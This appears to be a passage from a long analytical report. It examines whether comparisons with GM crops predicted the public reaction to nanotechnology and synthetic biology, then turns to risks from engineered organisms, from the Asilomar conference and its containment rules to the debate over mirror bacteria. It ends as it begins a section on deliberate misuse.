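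The idea spread among people with a financial stake in the field. The journalist Howard Lovy (2004) wrote that people who "wear pinstripes and not patchouli oil" had been chanting "No More GMO" for years. In 2008 David Rejeski, director of the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, told a Senate subcommittee that consumers might one day choose products with a "No-Nano" label if government and industry did not build public confidence.

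In Europe, people often asked whether nanotechnology was "the next GM". In *From Bio to Nano*, Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues gave a different answer from Colvin's. Early in 2004 they interviewed ten people who had regulated, promoted or campaigned against GM crops in Britain and Europe, and they concluded that regulators had asked too narrow a question. Under European rules of 1990, officials assessed each GM crop separately for direct harm to health or the environment. John Beringer, who had chaired the British advisory committee, said that one insect-resistant crop on a small part of the country's farmland would have little effect on birds, but the effect would be enormous if every farmer grew such crops. Officials had no way to add up the effects of separate approvals. People also worried about who controlled the food supply and whether shoppers would have a choice. The assessment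 didn't cover those worries, so people expressed them as arguments about safety, and official assurances that the crops were safe did not answer them.

Some interviewees blamed campaigners and the press for inventing the fear. Kearnes and colleagues reply that the big British campaign groups were slow to act. Greenpeace protested against the first shipment of GM soya in 1996 but did not know what to do next, and Friends of the Earth took up the issue only in 1998. The researchers relied partly on their own experience of these campaigns, so they were not neutral observers, but the dates support their claim that the groups were slow.

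The case of GM crops therefore led Colvin to expect the public to change its mind, and Kearnes and his colleagues to expect regulators to repeat a mistake. Kearnes and his colleagues thought a direct comparison of the two technologies was "probably of limited value", and their warning about regulators could be right even if nobody ever protested against nanotechnology.

### Objections from 2006

Two articles published in 2006 attacked the comparison while it was still popular, one by the philosopher Ronald Sandler and his colleague W. D. Kay, and the other by Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology. Rip objected that GM crops had never gone from "wow" to "yuck". According to *Nanophobia-phobia* (2006), a blog post about his article, he pointed out that critical debate about genetic engineering "was present from the beginning", in the 1970s. McCray adds that the last stage is wrong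 too, because the large agricultural companies prospered even after the public reacted against their products. Only "yuck", then, of Colvin's three stages fits the history of GM crops. The comparison therefore fails Bartha's first condition, a clear connection within the source, whether or not nanotechnology resembles GM crops.

GM crops also differ from most nanotechnology products in an important way. They are living things that companies release into the open and that people eat. McCray, who cites both articles, thinks such products were almost certain to cause protests. Most nanotechnology products are neither alive nor edible, and few people have strong feelings about how natural a product such as a tennis racket should be. Sandler and Kay concluded that the comparison overstated the likelihood of a GM-style backlash. They also thought it gave people the wrong idea of what public engagement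 is for. An official who consults citizens to prevent a backlash will count the consultation as a success if nobody objects, even if there were good reasons to object.

Rip's *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006) explains why the idea spread anyway. For Rip, a folk theory is a generalisation that people draw from experience and act on without checking it systematically. Soft Machines' *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists* describes his best example, a widespread fear among insiders that a film of Crichton's novel *Prey* would cause a major backlash. Yet more of the book's readers came away interested and positive about nanotechnology than the reverse. Rip called this fear of public fear "nanophobia-phobia". He had found something similar among chemists in 1982. The public was less enthusiastic about chemistry than the chemists were, but much less hostile than they thought.

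### What people said in surveys

Terre Satterfield of the University of British Columbia and her colleagues pooled 22 surveys from North America, Europe and Japan. *Public attitudes to nanotechnology* (2009), a university summary of their study, reports that people who saw more benefits than risks outnumbered those who saw more risks by 3 to 1. But 44% had no opinion, which surprised the researchers. If everyone else took a side, about 42% saw more benefits and 14% saw more risks. If all the undecided people had later turned against nanotechnology, opponents would have outnumbered supporters by 58 to 42. Satterfield said that judgments "could go either way".

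Most people knew very little about nanotechnology. *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* (Besley, 2010) reports yearly telephone polls of about 1,000 Americans. The share who had heard nothing at all about nanotechnology was 42% in 2006 and 2007, 49% in 2008 and 37% in 2009. News coverage was rare and mostly about technical progress.

Opinions this weak depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a 2006 survey that offered four answers and no "don't know", although people could skip the question, 53% of Americans said the benefits would outweigh the risks and 36% said the opposite, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. The samples differ, but nanotechnology's lead seems to shrink when people without a firm view have to choose. Questions about risk alone produce even more negative answers. *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders* found that 66% of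 the public agreed that nanotechnology posed a risk to their health, compared with 27% of academics. For nanotechnology in food, the figures were 85% and 55%. But people can agree that a technology is risky without opposing it.

ASU News' *Nanotech's impacts worry scientists* describes how researchers compared a national telephone survey of the American public with the answers of 363 leading nanotechnology scientists and engineers. On some questions about health and the environment, the scientists were more worried than the public. With nuclear power and GM food, by contrast, experts usually tried to reassure a more anxious public.

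Food stands out in several surveys, as one would expect from Sandler and Kay's argument. Besley cites a study by Michael Siegrist in which people found food with a health benefit from nanotechnology less attractive than unmodified food. In a representative survey of 1,000 Germans, the product's use mattered more than people's feelings about nanotechnology. Of those with a negative feeling about it, 69% would still buy nano-products for treating surfaces, but only 46% of those with a very positive feeling would buy nano-food.

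### An experiment on information and values

In several surveys, the people who knew most about nanotechnology liked it most. Many researchers inferred that support would grow as the public learned more. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested this inference against the rival idea that people fit new information to their existing values.

They surveyed 1,862 Americans online in December 2006. About 1,500 read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on benefits, such as stronger materials and better treatments for disease, and one on risks, such as harm from inhaling nanomaterials and invisible monitoring devices. The researchers had separately measured people's values on two scales, one from *hierarchical* to *egalitarian* and the other from *individualist* to *communitarian*. The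 second scale measures how far people put the freedom of individuals and markets before the interests of the group. Everyone then rated nanotechnology from 1 (the risks greatly outweigh the benefits) to 4 (the benefits greatly outweigh the risks).

| Values | Average rating, definition only | Average rating, with balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 |
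| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

Balanced information barely changed the overall average, but it moved people with different values in opposite directions. Egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favourable than hierarchical individualists when given only a definition, but 0.24 points less favourable when given balanced information.

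Kahan and colleagues also explained why 81% of the people who already knew something about nanotechnology expected more benefit than risk, compared with 47% of the rest. The people who knew something were also less worried about guns, mad cow disease, nuclear power and gay marriage, which reading about nanotechnology can't have caused. More likely, an individualist outlook made them both curious about new technology and relaxed about risk.

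The paper's claim that the results "strongly confirmed" polarisation is too strong. The shifts are at most 0.16 points on a scale from 1 to 4, the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance, and the informed group averaged fewer than 90 people per combination of values. The evidence against the idea that information brings approval is better, since the average did not rise at all. The journal version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), also reports no support for that idea.

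Other experiments fit the view that opinion was easy to move. Besley describes one by Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie in which descriptions that mentioned only risks or only benefits changed how people weighed the two. In another, some people went from having no opinion to expecting mainly benefits after reading a few paragraphs of basic information, but those who changed were more often men, Republicans and people with more education.

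These results predict that opinion will divide only if people start paying attention, and they do not predict a revolt like the one against GM food. John Gastil, who worked on the experiment, said in the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology* that attitudes might divide as nanotechnology became more prominent, as they had over nuclear power or climate change. It never became much more prominent, so nobody has tested his forecast outside a survey.

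### Synthetic biology as the next "next GM"

By the time it was clear that nanotechnology had not provoked a public backlash, officials were already predicting one for synthetic biology. The comparison with GM crops fit synthetic biology better, because it modifies living things and some of its products are food. *Upstream engagement and the governance of science* describes public acceptance as a shadow over many of the life sciences. *From experiments of concern to groups of concern* (2020) finds that Britain's experience with GM crops shaped most proposals there for governing synthetic biology. In *The Construction of Imaginaries of the Public as a Threat*, Marris adapts Rip's joke and calls the official mood "synbiophobia-phobia". She argues that institutions' fear of a public scare was the driving force behind public engagement with synthetic biology.

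The largest recent survey gives them little reason for that fear. In the summer of 2023, Rook, Zwart and Dogterom asked 8,382 people in 13 European countries about cells that scientists would build from non-living parts (*Public attitudes to potential synthetic cells applications*, 2025). Each person read one of three short stories about a future use. In the first, a man whose cancer treatment has stopped working accepts an injection of synthetic cells, and 82% of readers found his decision acceptable. For the other two, about turning greenhouse gas into biofuel and recycling factory waste, 68 to 69% approved. Between 7 and 12% rejected each use. The recycling story scored lowest in France, but even there the average answer was on the favourable side of neutral.

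However, the survey was not a hard test, because Rook and colleagues chose fields that people had liked in earlier studies, and the stories mention benefits but no specific dangers. None of the stories involves food, which people had been less willing to accept in earlier surveys. We also can't learn much from the answers about what people think of the general idea of making life. In an earlier American telephone survey they cite, more than a quarter of respondents agreed that creating artificial life was morally wrong.

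When researchers ask about a technology rather than a particular use of it, many people decline to take sides. *Meaning of Ambiguity*, a survey of 994 people in Japan, offered three undecided answers. It found that 17.1% supported developing synthetic biology and 4.0% opposed it, while 31.0% both agreed and disagreed, 30.3% could not judge yet, and 17.6% felt unable to judge by themselves. A standard poll would have put most of the undecided respondents into a single "don't know" group, although people with mixed feelings may react differently to bad news than people who have never thought about the matter.

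### What happened

No mass movement against nanotechnology appeared. *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies*, published on the website Making Science Public in 2018, observed that the field had never provoked the outcry academics anticipated, and that the excitement of 2003 to 2006 had also faded. In 2014, the same website's *Making synthetic biology public* questioned whether there was any public debate about synthetic biology. Bauer and Bogner's *Let's (not) talk about synthetic biology* (2020) still found no broad debate after a decade of events meant to start one.

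Some groups did oppose nanotechnology. The ETC Group, Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth Australia called for a ban on production until researchers understood the risks. In France, activists disrupted a national public debate on nanotechnology in 2009 and 2010, and the organisers cut short or cancelled several meetings.

The worst attacks took place in Mexico. In August 2011 a package bomb injured two professors at the Monterrey Institute of Technology. According to Physics Today's *Nanotechnologists are targets of Unabomber copycat* (2011), it was the latest in a series of attacks by Individuals Tending Towards Savagery, a group, or perhaps one person posing as a group, inspired by the American bomber Theodore Kaczynski. The group had also claimed two attacks on another researcher that spring. In its manifesto, it named five more nanotechnology scientists and warned that nanotechnology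 would turn the Earth into grey goo ruled by intelligent machines. The ETC Group condemned the bombings.

These attacks are not evidence of a public backlash, and favourable polls could not have ruled them out, because a handful of people can build bombs whatever everyone else thinks. People who predicted another GM controversy were worried about lost sales and restrictive laws, and the comparison gave them no reason to think about the safety of individual researchers. The bombers drew on the idea of grey goo, which even the engineer who coined the term by then regarded as a distraction.

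### Explanations for the calm

The simplest explanation is that the comparison with GM food was poor. Most nanotechnology products lacked the features that made GM food controversial, so there was little reason to expect a revolt. Rip argued this in advance, as did Sandler and Kay, when the opposite view was more popular, which counts in their favor. The surveys on food also fit their argument. If they are right, however, nano-food should have been an exception, and the lack of a large controversy over it needs another explanation. People may not have noticed such food on sale. *Calling controversy* (2012) adds that the setting in which a technology arrives matters as much as the technology itself, so a closer match between the products would not have guaranteed the same reaction.

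Others credit public engagement. Torgersen and Schmidt (2013), in *Frames and comparators*, report that people have often linked nanotechnology's good image to its many outreach activities. Mody (2008), in *The larger world of nano*, notes that research on the field's ethical and social issues barely existed before 2003 but had its own journal and professional society five years later. But this work can hardly have persuaded the public directly, since 37% of Americans had still heard nothing about nanotechnology in 2009. Kahan's experiment also suggests that balanced information would have divided people instead of winning them over. Engagement could have worked indirectly, for example by making companies more cautious about what they sold, but showing this would require evidence from companies.

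A third explanation is that there was no longer a single thing called nanotechnology to oppose. The physicist Richard Jones argues that nanotechnology was less a new scientific field than a "socio-political project", and doubts that it ever became a coherent discipline. As the money and excitement moved on, its products became ordinary paints, chips and medicines. This may explain why the public stayed calm, but not why it was calm to begin with. Besley reports that in mid-2010 one inventory listed more than 1,000 consumer products whose manufacturers said they used nanotechnology. One study questioned the inventory, but companies were clearly still advertising their use of nanotechnology, and the public was already calm.

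A fourth possibility is that nothing happened to provoke people. Satterfield and colleagues point out that disasters such as Chernobyl can quickly turn opinion, and nanotechnology had no such disaster. Promoters had dreaded news like the 2008 finding that long nanotubes act like asbestos in mice, yet it caused no backlash. That counts against the idea that opinion would collapse at the first bad result, but a mouse experiment is a much weaker test of that idea than widespread illness among workers would be.

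The explanations can all be partly true, and polls of the general public can't separate them, because the results would look the same whether engagement prevented a revolt or none was coming. Careful comparisons between countries would help, but governments tend to organise more engagement where they expect more trouble, so a simple comparison could make engagement look useless or even harmful. The French debate, for example, attracted the protests it was meant to make unnecessary. Better evidence would come from similar towns or products that received different amounts of engagement for reasons unrelated to expected opposition, and from company records showing whether consultation changed any decisions.

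Researchers could test the role of the label more easily by showing randomly chosen shoppers the same sunscreen or snack with and without the word "nano". If the word puts people off food but not sunscreen, that would support Sandler and Kay. If it puts people off both, the disappearance of the label probably did protect the industry. Sales figures could show whether people behave as they say they would. The European Union has required cosmetics makers to mark nanomaterials in their ingredient lists since 2013. Researchers could compare sales of the affected products before and after the change with sales of similar products without nanomaterials.

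## Accidents with engineered organisms: from recombinant DNA to mirror life

Before officials feared that a public revolt would threaten an industry's future, biologists worried that engineered organisms might escape from a laboratory and cause disease or damage the environment. Unlike a nanotube, an escaped microbe can multiply, so a small accident can grow into a large one.

### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

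In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Other strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, and colleagues asked whether an escaped bacterium might carry tumour genes into people. Berg put the experiment off. By 1973 joining DNA from different organisms had become much easier. In July 1974 a committee that Berg chaired asked scientists everywhere to defer certain experiments until they had met to discuss the dangers, and as far as anyone knows, they all did.

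The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. *Reconsidering Asilomar* (Russo) describes an elite group of scientists, policymakers and journalists. They feared that a bacterium might acquire genes for a toxin or for antibiotic resistance, that mammalian DNA might contain hidden viruses that bacteria would copy, and that a microbe with new abilities might disrupt its environment. Nobody could say how likely any of this was. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) admitted that little was known about how well laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory, and even less about whether added DNA would help them.

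The participants agreed that most of the work should resume, with containment that matched the estimated risk of each experiment.

| Containment | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes, with no sign of added danger | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets |
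| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, weakened bacteria |
| High | Making an organism that could cause severe disease or ecological disruption | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
| None adequate, so deferred | Copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, or toxin genes | Not to be done yet |

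Most of these precautions came from laboratories that already handled disease-causing microbes. Applying them to engineered bacteria also relied on an analogy, and the microbes it drew on were well studied. An engineered bacterium would escape the way other bacteria do, through air, drains and people's hands. Scientists could rely on that without knowing whether any of the new organisms was dangerous.

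The participants also proposed a barrier that hospital laboratories lacked: bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. They thought this would make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama soon produced such a strain, which needed chemicals that are scarce in nature.

Berg and colleagues called the risk levels "interim assignments", which scientists should revise upward or downward with experience. They wanted the strictest protection at the start, and expected many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they seemed.

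### Which fears experiments refuted

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar scheme into detailed guidelines in 1976. Some local governments thought the guidelines were not enough. At a 2025 workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the law professor Alta Charo recalled that some states and even municipalities regulated or banned certain research before the federal government did. Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months.

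Biologists changed their minds mostly because of evidence about K-12, the strain of *E. coli* they used for most of this work. Laboratories had kept it since 1922, and it had lost much of its ability to live anywhere else. When volunteers in Britain swallowed K-12, it disappeared from their guts within days. In 1977 infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting a piece of foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. Causing an epidemic takes many abilities at once, such as clinging to the gut wall, resisting the immune system and passing from person to person, and K-12 lacked most of them.

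An NIH team also tested the fear about tumour viruses directly. Under the strictest containment, it gave mice living *E. coli* that carried the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice. Bacteria with a single copy of this DNA did not infect the mice with polyoma, whether swallowed or injected. Some preparations of the recombinant DNA itself did cause infection, but much less readily than the virus. Meanwhile, other biologists had discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot edit out, so a random piece of animal DNA would seldom produce a working protein in a bacterium.

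The NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages from 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Drug companies now grow engineered bacteria in tanks of many thousands of litres. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted the alarm.

Experiments refuted the fear that ordinary laboratory work would accidentally turn K-12 into an epidemic strain, and they made the danger from hidden tumour viruses look very remote. They did not refute the fears about toxin genes and highly dangerous microbes. A bacterium with a working toxin gene can make the toxin, so the hazard is real, and laboratories still contain it. American researchers still need NIH approval before they copy genes for the most lethal toxins. The reassuring evidence also depends heavily on the weakness of the host, so it is little reassurance about organisms that survive better outdoors than K-12.

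### What synthetic biology's assessors took from Asilomar

Synthetic biologists discussed rules for themselves at a 2006 meeting in Berkeley, which some saw as a second Asilomar. The ETC Group and 37 other organisations objected in an open letter. They regarded the first Asilomar as a warning, because scientists had set the agenda, limited it to technical safety and prevented stricter laws. In January 2007 the ETC Group published a long report that called the field "extreme genetic engineering", as Torgersen and Schmidt note. The group saw synthetic biology as a continuation of GM crops by more powerful means and expected companies to use it to take control of natural resources. It asked governments to ban the release of newly synthesised organisms until there had been a wide public debate.

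President Obama's bioethics commission reached nearly the opposite conclusion in December 2010. It found no need for a moratorium or a new agency and recommended "prudent vigilance", meaning that officials should keep reassessing the risks as the field developed. Asilomar's organisers had given similar advice. The commission also wanted public deliberation "while the field is still young", a phrase that Torgersen and Schmidt quote as an example of valuing debate for its own sake. The ETC Group and dozens of allies called the report deeply flawed.

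The commission and the ETC Group disagreed more about which part of the 1975 meeting mattered than about what happened there. The commission borrowed the method of adjusting precautions to evidence, which had worked on the dangers scientists chose to examine. The ETC Group pointed to the people and subjects the meeting left out. Evidence that K-12 dies in the gut does not answer the group's questions about ownership or farmers' incomes.

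Torgersen and Schmidt describe three technologies that people used as "comparators" for synthetic biology, each of which suggested different topics for debate. When people compared it to GM crops, it looked like a source of conflict, and they argued about risk. When they compared it to nanotechnology, it looked like progress that needed responsible management, so experts would deal with the risks while everyone else discussed benefits. When they compared it to computing, it looked like a "gadget", a cool tool for students and hobbyists, and the main danger was misuse. Many of synthetic biology's founders had come from computing, and they talked about living cells in terms of circuits and devices.

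In 2013 they saw no way to tell which comparator was more plausible, which was fair as a forecast of public debate. Bauer and Bogner later found that organised discussions emphasised social progress and gave less attention to ethics, risk and economics than earlier debates about biotechnology had. This resembles the pattern for nanotechnology. For accidents, however, GM organisms are a much better comparator, because only they can reproduce. An assessor who wants to know what happens after an escape should start with them, even if the public prefers to talk about gadgets.

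### Were redesigned organisms more of the same?

*"Meta-framing" and "re-connecting"*, a paper on what is new in synthetic biology, warns of a double rhetoric in which "everything is new" and "everything is the same". Torgersen and Schmidt suggest that scientists used both claims because calling the field new may have helped them with funding agencies, while many also considered it an extension of genetic engineering. This inconsistency does not show which claim is right.

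Venter's 2010 bacterium is good evidence for "the same". His team synthesized a nearly exact copy of a natural goat microbe's genome and put it into a cell of a closely related species. The result behaved much like the natural microbe. Most other projects put new genes into yeast or *E. coli*, which biologists knew well. Extra genes also tend to slow a microbe down, because it spends energy on products useful only to its makers. It therefore usually loses to wild competitors.

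The argument that synthetic biology is new is about how to assess its risks. To judge a GM maize plant, European regulators compare it with ordinary maize and study the differences. This works for a plant that has one extra protein and is otherwise familiar, but less well for an organism with dozens of genes from many sources, because there is no obvious parent to compare it with and the parts may affect one another. In 2016 Venter's institute built a bacterium with only 473 genes, and the function of 149 of them was unknown.

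Some redesigned organisms also lack a natural weakness. Researchers in Cambridge, England, rewrote the genetic code of *E. coli* so that the viruses they tested could no longer multiply in it. Others later found viruses that could, and altered the code again. These bacteria are still laboratory strains with many disadvantages outdoors, but past experience with K-12 covers only some of the reasons they might stay harmless. "More of the same" therefore reasonably describes most of the organisms people had made by 2010, but it is a poor assumption about everything they might make later.

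### Escapes since 1975

Engineered organisms have escaped several times. In 2003, wind spread pollen and seed from trial fields of a herbicide-resistant lawn grass in Oregon. The pollen fertilised other grass as far as 21 kilometres away, and the resistant grass was still growing along irrigation canals many years later. In Brazil, zebrafish with genes for fluorescent colours escaped from fish farms and were breeding in streams by 2022. Neither the grass nor the fish is known to have driven out other species, although nobody has monitored the fish for long.

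The most expensive escape involved an experimental herbicide-resistant rice. In 2006 American officials announced that traces of it had turned up in the country's ordinary long-grain rice. Foreign buyers turned shipments away, the price fell, and in 2011 the developer, Bayer, agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million. The losses came from customers' rules and preferences rather than from harm to people or fields.

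Laboratory workers have also infected themselves with engineered strains of vaccinia, the virus used in the smallpox vaccine. No known epidemic has come from an engineered organism. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told the National Academies workshop that there was no credible evidence of genetic modification in the virus that causes Covid-19, though some people suspect it was engineered. Whether a natural virus escaped from a laboratory is a separate question that is still disputed.

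Engineered plants and fish have escaped, as people feared, but the record does not support the fear that escape would usually be a disaster. Nearly all these organisms were familiar ones with a few added traits. Resistance to a weedkiller does not help a plant that nobody sprays, so there was little reason to expect a resistant plant to take over a forest.

### The malaria drug made by yeast

The ETC Group also warned that synthetic biology would ruin farmers. Its best-known example was artemisinin, a malaria drug that comes from sweet wormwood, which tens of thousands of smallholders grow in China, Vietnam and East Africa. With $42.6 million from the Gates Foundation, the Berkeley engineer Jay Keasling and the company Amyris altered yeast to make a chemical that a factory could turn into artemisinin. The French drug company Sanofi began large-scale production in 2013 and planned to make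 50 to 60 tonnes a year, about a third of what the world needed.

The warning had a strong precedent. The German company BASF began selling synthetic indigo in 1897, and within two decades it had taken most of the market from Indian growers. The property borrowed from this case is displacement, and its cause is easy to identify. Dye works bought synthetic indigo when it was cheaper and just as good. The same should happen to wormwood growers if yeast can make the drug for less.

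Sanofi's artemisinin could not compete on price with artemisinin from plants. Sanofi sold its product at cost, for about $350 to $400 a kilogram. Plant artemisinin had cost far more when the project began, but high prices led farmers to plant more wormwood, and by 2015 a kilogram cost less than $250. Sanofi's was at least 40% more expensive. The company made none that year and then sold the factory.

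The feared displacement is untested in this case, because yeast never produced a cheaper substitute. Artemisinin therefore does not prove the ETC Group wrong. Nor can yeast be blamed for the growers' troubles, which came mainly from their own boom and bust. The promise of a synthetic supply may have discouraged some planting, but that effect is hard to separate from the swings in price. The indigo comparison was useful in pointing to the gap between the synthetic and natural prices, though it gave no reason to assume that the synthetic product would be cheaper. It is just as relevant to the next crop that engineers try to replace.

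### The warning about mirror life

*Mirror life* means hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Many of life's molecules can take two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed building blocks and its DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse. In *Opening remarks* at the National Academies workshop, Smith (2025) traces concern about mirror life to a 1992 letter in *Science*, which suggested that it would be immune to attack from normal life.

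In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries published a much fuller warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Living things recognise one another's molecules largely by shape, so an immune system would probably detect a mirror bacterium poorly and have trouble responding to it. Mirror proteins, which chemists can already make, provide some evidence for this. They resist being cut into the fragments that the immune system uses to identify an invader, and they do not reliably trigger antibodies.

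Mirror bacteria might also escape many of the natural enemies that kill wild bacteria in huge numbers. The viruses that infect wild bacteria almost certainly could not infect them, and many of the larger microbes that eat bacteria and the competitors that poison them might fail too. Much natural food has the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria, but the researchers think there is enough food without any handedness for them to grow. The researchers could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans".

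They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, because the safeguards might fail or someone else could remove them. They saw no need to restrict work on mirror molecules, which do not reproduce and may make durable medicines.

Two of the group, writing in Think Global Health, add that some of the 38 had spent years working towards the technology. Those members had a professional reason to find the danger exaggerated, and most of the group say they were sceptical at first. Their warning therefore carries more weight than a campaigner's, though they could still be wrong about immunology. A 2026 panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) raised the opposite concern, that much of the recent effort to spread the alarm has come from philanthropies and networks devoted to existential risk.

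### Rabbits, bacteria and the order of the argument

Adamala and colleagues compare mirror bacteria to "an invasive species with few natural predators". Rabbits in Australia are the usual example of an invasive species. On its own, the comparison would be a fairly weak argument. Most species that people carry to a new continent die out or stay rare, and people remember the few that spread. Rabbits also found plenty of grass in Australia, whereas mirror bacteria would be unable to use much of the available food, which directly affects whether they would spread.

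But the comparison with invasive species comes late in the article, and the argument depends little on it. The reasons for expecting trouble concern how immune cells and viruses recognise their targets, so removing the comparison would leave them all intact. The prediction that the public would turn against nanotechnology, by contrast, rested almost entirely on the comparison with GM crops.

When a warning is based on a mechanism, readers can also tell what evidence would weaken it. Lethal infection becomes less likely if human immune cells turn out to recognise mirror molecules well, and uncontrolled spread becomes less likely if common soil microbes can digest them. A warning based on resemblance is usually harder to weaken with such findings, because its supporters can always point to another likeness.

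Reasoning from a plausible mechanism can still lead to the wrong conclusion. Scientists at Asilomar feared that mammalian DNA might contain a hidden tumour virus, that a bacterium might copy it and settle in someone's gut, and that the virus might then reach that person's cells. Each step was plausible, but K-12 did not settle in the gut and the virus did not reach the cells. Mirror life also needs several things to go wrong in turn. As an illustration, if an escaped mirror bacterium had a 50% chance each of surviving outdoors, infecting animals, spreading widely and outrunning countermeasures, the chance of all four would be about 6%, which would still be alarming for a harm of this size. This calculation treats the steps as independent, but reversed handedness is supposed to help the bacterium at nearly every step, so the true figure could be higher.

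### Doubts about the mechanism

Some of the best objections to the warning concern *glycans*, the carbohydrates that coat cells and help the immune system tell the body's own cells from invaders. According to the National Academies, Ratmir Derda and other scientists replied in 2025 that immune systems might recognise mirror glycans. The Academies' proceedings also mention a study suggesting that some antibodies prefer right-handed building blocks. The body might therefore make antibodies against a mirror bacterium, but nobody has tested this experimentally.

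Other participants questioned whether a mirror organism could survive in nature. Mirror-image amino acids and sugars already occur there in small amounts, so some microbes have encountered them before. Nicholas Adams, who co-chaired the planning committee, thought that natural barriers might limit progress towards creating such an organism. Survivorship bias is also a problem, because biologists know the organisms that succeeded, while the fossil record is full of others that did not. These points are reasons for doubt, but they do not show that the danger is small. Evading one part of the immune system can be enough to make a microbe deadly, and people born without a single important immune pathway often die young.

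Most estimates say it will become possible to build a mirror bacterium in one to three decades. BBC Science Focus reports that technical obstacles make it impossible for now. These timelines are a reason to doubt that the problem is urgent, although anything that speeds up biological research will shorten them. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that the people who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. But *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) says that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell.

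### Rules for an organism that does not exist

Asilomar's method was to begin with strict containment, run the experiments and relax the rules if nothing bad happened. Kalra and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, argue that this would not work for mirror life. Containment might become impossible as soon as an experiment first succeeded, and there would be few reliable warning signs beforehand. They therefore want governments to prevent the organism from being made at all.

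Scientists can still learn a good deal without making a mirror organism. For example, they can expose immune cells to mirror molecules. Adamala and colleagues recommend such studies, which would test separate steps in the argument but could not show how a whole organism would behave in a forest or a lung.

Charo advised the National Academies workshop on how to write a ban. In 2015 the organisers of a summit on human gene editing had called for a pause until there was a "societal consensus", without saying what that meant, and she regards such a pause as a disguised prohibition. Early bans on human cloning were so poorly defined that they covered laboratory work nobody had meant to stop. The 2024 warning avoids this second problem by distinguishing mirror molecules from mirror organisms. It is vaguer about what would change its conclusions, because it refers to "compelling evidence" of safety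 without specifying which results would be enough.

In a July 2025 draft report, a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, though Charo pointed out that nobody could enforce it. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for clear "red lines" well before the technology is feasible. One proposal at the Washington workshop was to draw such a line at the mirror ribosome, which would make a mirror cell's proteins. Other participants thought that large technical hurdles would remain even after someone had built one.

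The United States has gone further than most. On 20 July 2026 it barred federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent more harmful, and a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms (United States Government, 2026). Scientists who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funds for up to five years. The policy does not prohibit privately funded research, and doing so would need further legislation. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the policy controversy, reports that no government had yet passed a law against mirror-life research and that scientists disagreed about a ban. In the article, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight of dangerous pathogens, said the policy as a whole could prove either too lax or too strict in practice.

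Nield reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (November 2026) that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life. Detection would help enforce a ban and might give early warning of a release, but it would not remove bacteria that had already spread. A ban in one country would also do little if a laboratory elsewhere built the organism. Kalra and colleagues therefore advise the United States to start with China, share its risk assessments openly, and promise not to make mirror life even if it suspects that others are trying.

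## Deliberate misuse of synthetic biology: case reports and skill trials

An engineered organism that escapes by accident needs only to survive and spread, but deliberate misuse also requires someone with the intent and skill to do harm. In the 2000s, many scientists and security officials expected synthetic biology to make skill much less of an obstacle. They compared the field to computing, which had produced hackers.

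### Why people expected biological hackers

Synthetic biology in those years resembled the early personal computer industry. Engineers collected standard biological parts in an open registry, much as programmers share code. The price of made-to-order DNA was falling along "Carlson curves", which Rob Carlson first published. Hobbyists set up laboratories at home and in shared "hackerspaces". Carlson wrote in 2003 that "the advent of the home molecular laboratory is not far off", and the weapons expert Jonathan Tucker warned that a "hacker culture" might emerge once companies sold the tools as kits. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) collects many such statements.

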